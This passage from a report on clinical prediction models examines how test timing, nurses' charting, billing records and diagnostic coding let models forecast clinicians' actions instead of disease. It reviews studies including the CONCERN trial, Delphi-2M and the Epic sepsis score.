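Informative measurement also affects how much data a patient has. To study this, researchers need a measure of illness that doesn't come from counting record entries. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) used the class an anaesthetist assigns before a procedure, from 1 for a healthy patient to 4 for one whose severe disease constantly threatens life. They left out two higher classes, for patients close to death or brain-dead. The anaesthetist examines the patient and can ask relatives or other clinicians, but may also read the record, so the measure is only partly independent of the record.

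The researchers took 10,000 patients at three New York hospitals and counted the days in the previous year on which each had a laboratory result or a medication order. They adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, type of procedure and kind of admission.

| Anaesthetist's class | Days with laboratory results, relative to class 1 | Days with medication orders, relative to class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, mild disease | 1.47 | 1.74 |
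| 3, severe disease | 3.38 | 4.78 |
| 4, constant threat to life | 5.05 | 6.85 |

Records can be long for reasons other than illness. Patients whose diagnosis concerned pregnancy or childbirth averaged 6.3 days with laboratory results, compared with 5.2 for patients with diseases of the heart and circulation. Most pregnant women are presumably less ill than heart patients, but antenatal care involves many routine blood tests.

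These findings matter for model training because developers often drop patients with too little data. Rusanov and colleagues cite one study in which only 59.7% of 122,270 otherwise eligible patients had enough data to be included. They also cite work showing that requiring even one visit within a set period produces a sicker and older sample. The remaining training data then include few healthy people. The findings also support the suggestion by Doctor AI's developers that people with many visits tend to be sicker.

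### The same hour in intensive care

In intensive care, a test doesn't first require a visit, because every patient is already there. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Healthcare processes of laboratory tests for the prediction of mortality*, studied about 52,000 adult admissions at a third Boston hospital, where 12.3% of patients died before discharge. For each of 12 blood tests from the first 24 hours in intensive care, they compared a model that had only the test's value with one that also had the hour of the test and the number of repeats. The extra inputs raised the AUROC significantly for nine of the tests, but not for albumin, haematocrit or potassium.

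Timing was useful again, but the direction changed. For most of the tests, including the white cell count, patients tested between midnight and 6 am had the lowest mortality. In the Boston study of all patients, a test at that hour had been a bad sign.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference in setting, and hospital routine offers a plausible mechanism. Kervezee, Dashti and colleagues (2024), in *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, explain that hospitals usually collect blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the team's rounds three or four hours later. In intensive care, a blood test at 5 am is therefore mostly routine, and a test at another hour is more likely to mean that the patient has got worse. In a population that includes outpatients, a 5 am test indicates that the person is in hospital. A model that learned what a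 5 am test implies in one population would draw the opposite conclusion in the other, although blood cells behave the same way in both.

Zhang and colleagues are less convincing about the number of tests. Patients with six to ten measurements of potassium, glucose or haematocrit on the first day had the lowest mortality, and the researchers conclude that close monitoring of these values is needed to improve survival. This assumes that the testing itself helped. Some patients are tested often because a protocol calls for it, for example after planned heart surgery, and many of them would do well anyway. The researchers adjusted for severity and type of admission, but their observational comparison can't rule out that such patients explain the lower mortality.

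Informative measurement can even produce a false biological finding. Kervezee and colleagues describe how researchers saw blood glucose in critically ill patients vary over 24 hours and attributed the variation to the body clock. Later work found that at least part of the pattern came from more intensive sampling of sicker patients.

The same effect appears in an invented example where ten patients have constant glucose levels, nine at 7 mmol/L and one, who is sicker, at 13. Nurses test all ten at 6 am but only the sicker patient at 3 am. The average recorded value is 13 at 3 am and 7.6 at 6 am, which looks like a sharp fall overnight. In the real data, the daily pattern shrank greatly when the researchers weighted each value by the time it covered, so that frequent tests no longer counted for more.

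### Giving the gap to the model

Developers can still use the timing of tests. Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers lose information when they treat the effects of care processes as noise. A test ordered at 4 am reflects a physician's experience and overall impression of the patient, most of which is never coded. They suggest that researchers with insurance claims but no test results could guess which results were abnormal by looking for tests that were quickly repeated. But they warn that a model built this way might be useful only at the hospitals that supplied the data.

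The simplest way to use the signal is a missing-value indicator, an extra input m that is 1 if nobody measured the value and 0 if somebody did. In a model that adds up its inputs,

score = b × (the value, or a fixed number if it is missing) + c × m + the other inputs

Training sets the weight c by comparing the outcomes of patients without the test with those of patients who had it. The usual alternative is imputation, which replaces the missing result with a plausible value and keeps no record that it was missing.

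Gao and colleagues compared the two approaches on 30,862 periods in which patients at a Belgian hospital had a central line, a catheter that ends in a large vein. The models predicted whether the line would lead to a bloodstream infection within seven days, and 970 of the periods ended in such an infection. The highest average AUROC was 0.782 for models with indicators, 0.776 for models that filled gaps with the median or most common value, and 0.768 for models that used regression to predict the missing values. Adding indicators to the more elaborate imputation methods improved their results, but barely above what indicators achieved alone.

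The advantage is consistent but small. The model correctly ranks about six more of every 1,000 pairs of patients. Sharafoddini and colleagues (2019) also found that indicators improved predictions of death in intensive care by a statistically significant margin.

Gao and colleagues caution that indicators work only while the reasons for missing entries stay the same. If a hospital starts requiring nurses to tick a box for every routine check, a missing entry no longer means the nurse saw nothing wrong. Orders for the immunosuppressant ciclosporin, one of the study's inputs, became rare at the hospital after 2017, which changed what a missing order meant.

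A sequence model doesn't need a separate indicator of whether a test was done. If a patient had no troponin test, none appears in the list of events, and models that take in dates or waiting times also receive the gaps between tests. Developers therefore use informative measurement without explicitly deciding to, and would have to take deliberate steps to exclude it, such as statistically modelling visits and test orders.

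### A warning score built from nurses' worry

The strongest evidence that this signal can help patients comes from CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs, or registered nurses), a system built to use it. CONCERN analyses how nurses document a hospital patient's care to estimate the risk that the patient is about to deteriorate. Nurses often notice that something is wrong before the vital signs change. In *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) point out that other staff rarely read the places where nurses write these concerns. On paper, a nurse could circle a worrying value in red or clip a coloured note to the chart, but electronic records have no good equivalent.

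CONCERN looks for patterns in the record that suggest a nurse is worried about a patient. In UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study*, Gleason, a nurse researcher, gives the examples of a nurse taking vital signs more often than usual or in the middle of the night, or giving more as-needed medicines. CONCERN turns such patterns into a risk score every hour and shows it in the chart, where clinicians can click for details. It doesn't interrupt them with an alarm.

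A one-year randomized trial of the system, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, covered more than 60,000 hospital stays in 74 clinical units at four hospitals in two US health systems. It was cluster-randomized, meaning that whole units were randomly assigned to get the score or continue with usual care. Randomizing individual patients would have worked badly because the same nurses and physicians look after everyone on a unit and would carry their habits from one patient to the next.

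Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, the research team's own page, reports these differences from usual care:

| Outcome | Change in units with the score |
|---|---|
| Risk of death at any given moment in the stay | 35.6% lower |
| Length of stay | 11.2% shorter |
| Risk of sepsis | 7.5% lower |
| Unanticipated transfers to intensive care | 24.9% higher |

The reduction in deaths is relative. If 20 in 1,000 patients would have died under usual care, it would prevent about seven of those deaths. That would still be a remarkable effect from displaying a number on a screen. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the average stay was more than half a day shorter.

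Unanticipated transfers rose, although the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed them among the outcomes that the team hoped to reduce. The team now interprets the increase as a sign that clinicians stepped in earlier. In support, it reports that among 1,013 stays with an unanticipated transfer, patients from CONCERN units died less often than patients from the other units.

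That comparison is weaker evidence than the main trial. If the score prompts clinicians to transfer patients who are less ill, the death rate among transferred patients will fall even if the transfer helps nobody. A second analysis found that patients with sepsis did better when they moved to intensive care soon after their score rose, but it included only 54 patients. The overall fall in deaths counts everyone on the randomized units, so it doesn't have this problem, and it makes the team's explanation more believable.

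Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues doubted that forecasts based on clinicians' actions would help with decisions, since a physician already knows why they ordered a test. This objection may not apply to CONCERN, because the nurse who is worried isn't the physician making the decision. If a nurse checks on a patient four times in a night, the score makes that visible to a physician who wasn't there. The trial didn't test this explanation directly. It compared the score with usual care, so it can't show whether a score based on the vital signs themselves would have done as well in the same display.

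A score based on nurses' charting habits may not work as well in other hospitals. Gleason notes that charting differs between hospitals, between units and even between nurses on the same unit, and that nurses on a busy shift may enter vital signs long after taking them. She also suggests that the system may encourage nurses to show their worry through their charting, which would change the data that the score depends on. So far the approach seems to hold up fairly well elsewhere. Columbia University lists an independent validation on data from 208 US hospitals, which found that documentation patterns could predict deterioration outside the health systems where the team developed the model. That study tested the predictions, not whether the fall in deaths carries over to other hospitals. The team is now studying the system's use at five health systems.

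## Testing whether trained models read the patient or the clinician

Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a blood test often forecast survival better than its result, but they deliberately used simple models, so their findings don't show whether a network given a patient's whole history relies on the same cues. To find out, researchers have trained networks on clinicians' actions alone, removed one kind of information at a time, and discarded forecasts made after clinicians had begun to act.

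### Training on the bill alone

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could perform without any measurements of the patient. They used the Premier Healthcare Database, which contains American hospital billing data on what staff did and what supplies they used, but no test results, vital signs or notes.

The study covered 42.9 million admissions of more than one day at 973 hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The simplest model received only age, sex, race, marital status and type of insurance. Another also received information available when the patient arrived, such as whether the admission was an emergency and the admitting physician's specialty. The fullest model added every charge from the first calendar day as a sequence of up to 100 events, which it processed with a recurrent network of the type used in Doctor AI.

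The researchers compared this model with the 2018 study of whole hospital records, whose models received notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The comparison uses that study's best figure for each outcome, so the numbers here are slightly higher than the ranges given earlier.

| Outcome | AUROC, first-day charges | AUROC, full records | Share of the lead over chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 | 87% |
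| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 | 78% |
| Long stay (about a week or more) | 0.82 | 0.86 | 89% |

The last column divides the charge model's distance from 0.5 by the full-record model's distance. The charge model came this close with less data and less training. The database gives the day of each charge but no reliable time, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm contributed only half an hour of care, while the full-record models had 24 hours. Training the charge model took less than a day, compared with more than 200,000 hours of processor time for the benchmark. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues propose their figures as a minimum that a model should beat before its developers claim it can guide decisions about individual patients.

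That seems a sensible standard, but the result is weaker evidence about what full-record models have learned, partly because the two studies used different patients. The billing data came from 973 hospitals of all kinds and the benchmark data from two. AUROC depends on case mix, because patients who die are easier to tell apart from survivors when the sample includes many people at very low risk, such as mothers after a routine birth. Nobody trained both kinds of model on the same admissions, so the true gap could be wider or narrower than the one in the table.

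The charge model's accuracy also doesn't all come from clinicians' judgement. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues report that demographic and admission details, without any charges, captured most of the benchmark's signal on all three outcomes, and some of these details, such as age, aren't clinical decisions. Some charges also reveal the patient's state almost directly. For example, a ventilator charge shows that the patient could not breathe unaided, whoever ordered it.

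Even two models with exactly the same AUROC may rely on different information. Suppose that nurses measure everyone's blood pressure, and that it is low in 80% of the patients who will die and 20% of those who will survive. Suppose also that physicians order a lactate test for 80% of the patients who will die and 20% of the survivors. The AUROC of a yes-or-no sign is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two percentages, so each sign alone gives

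0.5 + ½ × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.80

If physicians order the test exactly when the blood pressure is low, the two signs pick out the same patients, and a model with both still scores 0.80. If the two signs are independent among the patients who die and among the survivors, a model with both scores about 0.90. In that case the physicians have noticed something that the blood pressure doesn't show.

The study shows that clinicians' actions on the first day are enough for a fairly good forecast. It does not show whether full-record models copy those actions or respond to the same physiology as the clinicians do. To find out, researchers need to combine the orders and the measurements in one model and see whether its forecasts improve. This study could not do that because the billing data contain no measurements.

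The researchers also trained a model only on stays that hospitals had billed as heart attacks and compared it with the general model on heart-attack stays from 2018. The specialised model did better, even though the general model had about a hundred times as many training examples, because heart attacks make up only about 1% of admissions.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues think this happens because the same charge means different things in different settings. Nearly every heart-attack patient has a troponin test, so the order gives little information, and departures from standard care are more informative. They conclude that the forecasts depend heavily on a clinician having already made the diagnosis.

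The experiment can't confirm this, because a specialised model may also do better with purely physical measurements. A slow pulse, for instance, means something different in an athlete with a broken leg than in someone with a damaged heart. The specialised model would also be hard to use in practice, because hospitals settle the billing category after discharge and would not know for certain on the first day which patients it was for. The researchers accept that choosing the right model in advance is a major challenge.

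They do suggest one clinical use for a model based on clinicians' actions. A hospital could run it alongside a model that reads scans for blood clots in the lungs. If the physician's actions after the scan imply low risk but the scan model predicts high risk, either the scan model has misread the image or the physician has missed something, and somebody should look again.

### Removing part of the input

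Another approach keeps the patients the same and changes the model's input. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) adapted Mistral-7B, a general-purpose language model, to the MIMIC-IV records from Boston. They wrote each patient's history out in words, with the name of every entry, any numerical value and the time since the previous entry. They trained the model to predict the next event in these histories, then fitted it to predict four outcomes. To see which elements of the input the model needed, they repeated the experiment with one element missing.

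| Input | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.932 | 0.775 |
| No elapsed times | 0.887 | 0.794 | 0.931 | 0.772 |
| No numerical values | 0.851 | 0.759 | 0.913 | 0.752 |
| Meaningless identifiers instead of names | 0.766 | 0.702 | 0.873 | 0.736 |

Removing the values lowered the AUROC by 0.019 to 0.036, far more than the variation of about 0.001 between repeated runs. Gupta and colleagues suggest that without the values the model can no longer distinguish normal results from abnormal ones. But it still had records of which tests staff had run, which drugs they had given and which diagnoses they had entered, and with these it kept 88% to 96% of its improvement over chance.

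AUROC may understate the loss for rare outcomes. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) gives more weight to the share of flagged patients who actually have the outcome. For death in intensive care, AUPRC fell from 0.424 to 0.346 without the values, a loss of almost a fifth. The values therefore seem to matter most for identifying the few patients in the greatest danger.

Removing the elapsed times made almost no difference, but this need not contradict what Agniel and colleagues found about the gap between tests. The entries stayed in chronological order, and a run of five white cell counts still suggests that somebody was worried, even without the hours between them. The text never included the time of day, so the experiment couldn't show whether a test at 4 am carries a signal for this model.

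Replacing the names of entries with meaningless identifiers hurt the forecasts most. Mistral-7B had learned from ordinary text what the names of drugs and diseases mean, and this helped its forecasts. Such text covers both diseases and how clinicians treat them, so we can't tell from this result which kind of knowledge the model used.

In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) removed whole categories of entry from patient records. They used EHRSHOT, a public benchmark with 15 forecasting tasks and the records of 6,739 patients treated at Stanford. They wrote each record as a plain list with the latest entry for every code, and a language model turned the list into numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression to those numbers for each task.

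Removing all laboratory entries made the model much worse at forecasting later laboratory results, such as low platelets or low sodium, but only slightly worse at other tasks. Removing diagnoses, medications or procedures also had little effect overall. When the researchers kept only one of these four categories, results across the task groups were roughly similar whichever one they kept, but never as good as with the full record.

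The overlap between categories explains much of this. A diabetes code usually comes with metformin and blood-sugar tests, so deleting one of the three leaves the other two. Deleting an input measures what it adds to the rest, as in the blood pressure and lactate example. A model could rely heavily on laboratory orders and still lose little performance when they are removed, if the prescriptions identify the same patients.

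The choice of entries also mattered more for tasks that depend on the patient's present condition than for tasks that hardly do. When Hegselmann and colleagues kept the first entry for each code instead of the latest, the average AUROC for forecasting laboratory results fell from 0.842 to 0.715. For new diagnoses, such as high blood pressure or lupus, it rose slightly, from 0.714 to 0.731, though the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. An old potassium result is little help in predicting tomorrow's potassium, but an old record seems about as useful as a new one for predicting whether a person will be diagnosed with lupus within a year. Adding dates to the list didn't help overall, which agrees with the result for MIMIC-IV.

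In *Bi-Axial Transformers*, DeVries, Christensen and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in both directions on intensive care data. The data came from 11,988 stays of about 48 hours, in which roughly 14% of patients died. They arranged each stay as a grid of 37 measurements over time. About 84% of the grid was empty because staff take most measurements only occasionally.

The researchers trained three transformers with one element missing, and then with only one element present. One of the single-element versions received only a grid of ones and zeros marking which measurements staff had taken. It forecast death better than chance, so the pattern of measurement alone has some predictive value. But the performance of all three transformers fell most when the researchers removed the readings, and every version that kept the readings performed nearly as well as the full model.

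The pattern of measurement may still matter even when a model has the readings. Removing the ones and zeros that mark which readings are missing presumably doesn't hide the pattern, because the model still receives a filler value for each missing reading and can learn to recognise it. DeVries and colleagues also looked at one patient who died and found that the network connected some of the patient's readings strongly to gaps. This case shows that the network can make such connections, but not how often it does.

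*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the pattern of testing, using almost 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients at a Munich hospital who had ovarian cancer or multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Its transformer took 10 to 30 days of results and forecast which of 162 complications would newly appear in the record over the next two years.

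The team tried to keep clinicians' decisions out of the input. They used only 39 routine tests and averaged repeat tests from the same day, because repeats usually reflect acute concern. A separate network filled every gap with an estimate, so the forecasting network's input didn't show which tests a clinician had ordered. It still showed how many days had tests and how far apart those days were.

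A model given only the number of measurements and the length of time they covered reached an average AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. Information about how closely clinicians watched a patient was therefore enough to achieve almost two thirds of the full model's improvement over chance.

Lübberstedt and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the forecasts depend on the values. Their evidence is that the AUROC dropped to 0.57 when they swapped the tests around, so that the network might receive a sodium value where it expected albumin. This shows that the network uses the values, but it probably exaggerates how much they add. The swapped input still contained the number and spacing of test days, yet the score was lower than the score from counts alone, so the scrambled values seem to have misled the network as well as deprived it of information. The comparison between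 0.649 and 0.734 is a better measure of the values' contribution.

### Forecasts from before anyone acted

A model's warning can look early even when it comes after the physician has already acted. Suppose a patient arrives at 10 am with a fever. At noon a physician suspects sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The model triggers an alarm at 1 pm, and at 3 pm the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A developer who measures against the criteria will credit the model with two hours' notice, although the physician suspected sepsis an hour before the alarm.

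*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score that a large American vendor built into its record software. The data covered about 77,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, of which about 5% involved sepsis. The researchers counted antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had already recognised the problem.

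The AUROC was 0.62 for forecasts made before patients met the sepsis criteria. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers also excluded forecasts made after clinicians had started to act. This suggests that the score's modest ability to find patients with sepsis came from forecasts made once clinicians were already responding.

The study tested the first version of the Epic model, a logistic regression much simpler than the networks in this report. Epic has since released a second version that hospitals can train on their own patients. The 2024 figures don't apply to that version, and they don't show how a sequence model would perform under the same rule.

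The test is also hard for any model, because it leaves only the hours when patients were least ill. Vital signs and blood results may not have changed much by then, so a score based only on physiology would do worse in those hours too. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the drop from 0.62 to 0.47 arises because the model copied clinicians' suspicion and how much because early disease is harder to detect. The distinction may matter little to a hospital, since a warning that works only after treatment begins is not much use.

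This rule is harder to apply to outcomes that develop over years, because no single order marks when clinicians began to suspect them. Researchers can instead leave a gap between the last input and the outcome. Lübberstedt and colleagues did this because tests shortly before a diagnosis may be part of the investigation that led to it. They excluded complications recorded within 30, 60, 90 or 180 days of the last laboratory result.

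The forecasts stayed better than chance for all eight groups of outcomes at every gap. With a 90-day gap, the AUROC for death was 0.696, against 0.697 without one. The other forecasts fell by between 0.030, for myelodysplastic syndromes (a group of bone marrow disorders), and 0.062, for bacterial infections. The forecast for type 2 diabetes fell to 0.589, with an uncertainty range that reached almost down to chance. We would expect this pattern if the investigation before a diagnosis had been helping the other forecasts, because death doesn't depend on a clinician's suspicion.

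But an infection develops within days, so three months beforehand there may be no sign of it in the blood. The drop for infections could therefore come from biology as easily as from coding. The gap also makes the results less precise, because the test set had only 390 patients to begin with, and for five of the eight groups only 41% to 51% of the cases remained at 180 days.

Clinicians may already suspect a disease when a model predicts it, even if the diagnosis is recorded much later. A physician may watch a patient's kidneys for a year before entering a code for kidney disease, and that year's tests reflect the suspicion. The Michigan study avoided this problem by looking for the clinicians' first action, which was possible only because sepsis care starts with a few recognisable orders.

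### The evidence that models learn disease

Delphi-2M, a transformer that forecasts more than 1,000 diagnoses from a person's earlier ones, is good evidence that these models can forecast disease and not just the care that was logged. It receives no test orders or prescriptions, so it can't use a troponin test at 4 am as a cue. Shmatko and colleagues compared people of the same sex and similar age, so the model gets no credit for the fact that older people fall ill more often. Among UK Biobank participants held out of training, its average AUROC for a person's next diagnosis was 0.76.

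The researchers accept that many next diagnoses follow from an acute illness or refine an earlier diagnosis a few weeks later. When the model received only records from ten or more years before the diagnosis, the average was still 0.70. A physician's current suspicion can't explain a forecast from ten years earlier, though a person's long-standing habits of seeing doctors might explain some of it.

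The most demanding test used records from another country. Shmatko and colleagues applied the model, with its parameters unchanged, to the records of 1.93 million Danes aged 50 to 80 at the start of 2016. They gave it each person's diagnoses up to that date and compared its forecasts with the diagnoses of 2017, leaving out 2016. The average AUROC across 796 diagnoses was 0.67, compared with 0.69 for the same kind of test in the UK Biobank.

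This small loss is impressive because the Danish data lacked information on smoking, alcohol and body weight, and the researchers had to translate some older diagnoses from a previous coding system. Diseases that were easy to forecast in Britain also tended to be easy in Denmark, with a correlation of 0.76. A model that had learned only British coding habits would presumably have done much worse.

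Delphi-2M also predicted cardiovascular disease and dementia about as well as the risk scores clinicians use, and predicted death better than two standard scores. It generally beat MILTON, a machine-learning system that forecasts disease from 67 biological measurements, on the 410 diagnoses both cover.

Some of what the model learned about how risk changes over time matches known biology. In its forecasts, a cancer diagnosis raises the risk of death for years, while the effect of septicaemia (a blood infection) is large at first and then drops sharply. Conventional survival statistics for the same people showed the same pattern, and coding habits are unlikely to explain a pattern in deaths.

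The cancer study from Munich offers similar support. Lübberstedt and colleagues hid one laboratory test at a time and recorded which forecasts got worse. Hiding glucose did the most damage to forecasts of type 2 diabetes, and hiding estimates of how well the kidneys filter blood did the most damage to forecasts of kidney disease. Nobody had told the network which test went with which disease. But clinicians use these tests to decide when to enter the diagnosis, so a network could learn the link from their diagnostic rules as well as from the illness.

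A single blood test, HbA1c, also forecast diabetes better than Delphi-2M did from a lifetime of recorded diagnoses. This held both for the next diagnosis and for periods of up to 24 months. HbA1c is the share of a person's haemoglobin that has sugar attached to it, and it reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. UK Biobank took blood from its volunteers whether or not a physician had suspected anything, so the results did not depend on a physician's decision to order the test. The comparison favours HbA1c in one respect, because physicians use it to diagnose diabetes, and a person already close to the threshold is likely to have the diagnosis recorded soon.

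Shmatko and colleagues also had Delphi-2M generate the future health of about 63,600 people from the age of 60 onwards. In the first year, 17% of the generated diagnoses were correct, and after twenty years fewer than 14% were. A forecast from age and sex alone got 12% to 13% right. The researchers say that chance strongly affects any one person's health, and these results support this. A model with an average AUROC of 0.70 can still predict rather little about an individual.

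A simple summary of a patient's history can also often predict disease nearly as well as a sequence model. Ledebur, Devetak and Klimek (2026), in *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden*, trained a transformer on Austrian hospital diagnoses from 1997 to 2009 and tested it on 1.7 million people. They compared it with a model using only age, sex and the Elixhauser score, a weighted sum of 31 kinds of condition. The transformer did better for 93 of 131 groups of disease, but the median gain in AUROC over all 131 was only 0.006.

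The extra signal was more useful for separating people whom the simple model rated as equally risky. Within such groups, 60.6% of the people the transformer ranked highest died in hospital or received codes from at least two new disease groups over the next five years, compared with 48.6% of those it ranked lowest. The highest-ranked people had also been in hospital more often (5.1 previous visits against 3.2) and had more distinct diagnoses (8.2 against 4.6).

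This could mean that disease builds up faster in some people, as Ledebur and colleagues interpret it, or equally that people who go to hospital often have more chances to receive new codes. The researchers partly tested the second explanation by giving both models the number of days since the last admission, and the transformer kept its advantage. They didn't adjust for the number of visits.

The clearest sign that Delphi-2M has learned something about record-keeping comes from an audit by its developers, Shmatko and colleagues. Not every source of the UK Biobank's diagnoses is available for every person and period, and when one is missing, all the diagnoses that usually come from it are missing together. The audit found that the model uses this pattern in its predictions. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, its predicted rates were on average ten times higher in people whose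 history already contained another hospital record.

For example, 93% of septicaemia diagnoses come from hospitals, and the model predicted septicaemia at eight times the rate in people with any other hospital entry. Part of this increase must be real, since people who have been in hospital are sicker on average and some catch infections there. But Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of the associations are artefacts of how the UK Biobank assembled its data. They also found that diseases recorded in the same source influenced one another's predicted rates more strongly than diseases from different sources.

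The Danish result offers only limited reassurance about this bias. The Danish diagnoses came from a national register of hospital admissions, so an earlier entry also means an earlier hospital stay, and the diagnosis to be forecast is another hospital entry. A model that had learned only that people with hospital records tend to get more hospital diagnoses would be right in both countries. This is one reason success at a second site doesn't prove that a model has learned the disease.

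## When the predicted outcome is itself a clinician's entry

A model that receives only blood results and vital signs can still forecast care, because developers usually take the outcome from the same patient record. A model trained to predict prescriptions forecasts physicians' choices, and one trained to predict diabetes codes forecasts when the disease is diagnosed, not when it starts.

*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used the blood samples that every UK Biobank volunteer gave at enrolment to measure how often diabetes was present before it was recorded. Among people whose first diabetes record came in the following year, 48% already had HbA1c in the diabetic range, and another 26% were just below it. A model forecasting these "new" cases at enrolment would often have been predicting when somebody would notice an existing disease. Among people first recorded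 two to five years after enrolment, only 13% had been in the diabetic range, so the problem seems smaller for long-range forecasts.

Death is closer to a fact about the patient than a clinician's entry is, but death in hospital depends slightly on care because clinicians and families decide whether a dying patient stays on the ward or goes home.

### Equal disease, unequal testing

Suppose that two groups of 1,000 people each include 120 with kidney disease that nobody has found. Over the next year, physicians test 75% of the sick people in group A but only 40% of those in group B. The test is always right, and every positive result leads to a code. A model that knows which group a person belongs to, but nothing else useful, learns these risks:

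| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 120 | 120 |
| People who get a code | 90 | 48 |
| Forecast from a model calibrated to the codes | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| True risk | 12% | 12% |
| Sick people without a code | 30 | 72 |

Testing the model on held-out patients won't reveal the error, because those patients attended the same clinics. Their records contain codes for 9.0% of group A and 4.8% of group B, which match the model's forecasts. A model that gave everybody the true risk of 12% would seem to overestimate cases by a third in group A and by a factor of 2.5 in group B.

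The first model would also rank patients better than the rival when scored against the codes, with an AUROC of 0.58 versus 0.50, although both would score 0.50 against the disease itself. If the clinics offered a kidney test to everyone whose forecast from the first model was above 6%, they would invite all of group A and nobody from group B, which has more than twice as many undiagnosed patients.

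Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, call unequal testing rates between groups "disparate censorship" and examine when this makes a model rank one group less accurately than another. If the two groups have the same characteristics and the same risks, no gap appears, because the model can't tell them apart. In their simulations, the gap grew when the higher-risk group was tested less, but stayed small (at most 0.01 in AUROC) when the lower-risk group was tested less. These results concern ranking, though, and a model can rank both groups well while underestimating everyone's risk.

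Chang and colleagues also checked testing rates in the MIMIC-IV records from Boston. Black patients were significantly less likely than white patients to have several common tests during an admission, including blood counts, blood cultures and chest X-rays. This doesn't prove undertesting, as the researchers acknowledge, because the two groups may have come in with different illnesses.

### How much the codes miss

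Jeong and colleagues checked directly for under-recording in 186,449 UK Biobank participants with linked general-practice records. They looked for people whose enrolment blood test was in the disease range but who had no diagnosis or relevant treatment on record.

| Condition | No record at enrolment | Of these, recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 19% | 81% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 32% | 55% |
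| Anaemia | 62% | 31% |

Not all of these people had a disease that their physicians missed. One blood test does not establish a diagnosis, and a physician may reasonably decide that a slightly low haemoglobin needs no code. When UK Biobank remeasured some of the unrecorded participants a few years later, only 26% of those with anaemia-range values were still in that range. But even among people whose haemoglobin was at least 2 g/dL below the threshold, only 54% had a record within five years.

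Clinicians also recorded diabetes far more reliably in some kinds of patient than in others. Jeong and colleagues used age, sex, contacts with care and similar details to predict which people with diabetes-range values already had diabetes on record. It was on record for 20% of people in the tenth with the lowest predicted chance and 98% in the tenth with the highest. Some of this gap may arise because a diagnosis leads to more care.

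Developers can't assume that the codes always miss disadvantaged groups more often. People in the most deprived areas were 11 percentage points more likely than those in the least deprived to have their anaemia recorded within five years, and non-white participants were 14 points more likely than white ones.

To measure the effect on forecasts, the researchers trained one set of models on recorded diagnoses and another on the enrolment blood tests, with the same inputs. They compared how many undiagnosed people each set would find if clinics tested the 10% with the highest scores. Gradient-boosting models (ensembles of decision trees) trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer than those trained on blood tests. As in the example with two groups, the boosting model for anaemia that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting the condition itself, with the lowest AUROC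 for low haemoglobin at enrolment.

### Sepsis, defined partly by its treatment

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers construct the outcome from other entries. *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance* (Cohen, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method. A patient counts as having a suspected infection if staff gave an antibiotic within 72 hours after taking a blood culture, or took the culture within 24 hours after giving the antibiotic. The patient counts as septic if the SOFA score, which grades the failure of six organ systems, also rises by at least two points around that time.

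Physicians decide whether to order the culture and the antibiotic. *Rare Event Early Detection* (2026), which describes a dataset of injured patients in intensive care, uses only blood cultures because staff usually take them when they suspect sepsis, whereas they may take urine cultures as routine surveillance. Under such a rule, a patient whose sepsis nobody suspects is labeled as not having it.

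The label also affects what an early warning means. According to *How Compliant is Sepsis Treatment?* (2026), patients received antibiotics before the recorded onset in a substantial share of sepsis episodes in MIMIC-IV. An alarm before that onset may therefore come after the physician has acted, as with the Epic score in Michigan.

Cohen and colleagues tested how much the choice of onset time matters. They trained three kinds of model, including an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates like those in Doctor AI), on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, an earlier collection from the same Boston hospital. The main analysis excluded patients who developed sepsis within four hours of admission, so each definition of onset excluded a different set of patients. The table gives the LSTM's AUROC under that rule and with the strictest exclusions applied to every definition.

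| Onset of sepsis | Main analysis | Strictest exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | 0.805 | 0.796 |
| Clinician's suspicion of infection | 0.856 | 0.805 |
| Whichever came first | 0.793 | 0.793 |

In the main analysis, the clinician's suspicion appeared much easier to forecast than the organ failure. Most of that difference disappeared with the strictest exclusions, so it came mainly from which patients stayed in the data. A developer could still gain six points of AUROC by changing the outcome definition, more than the one to five points that separated the three kinds of model.

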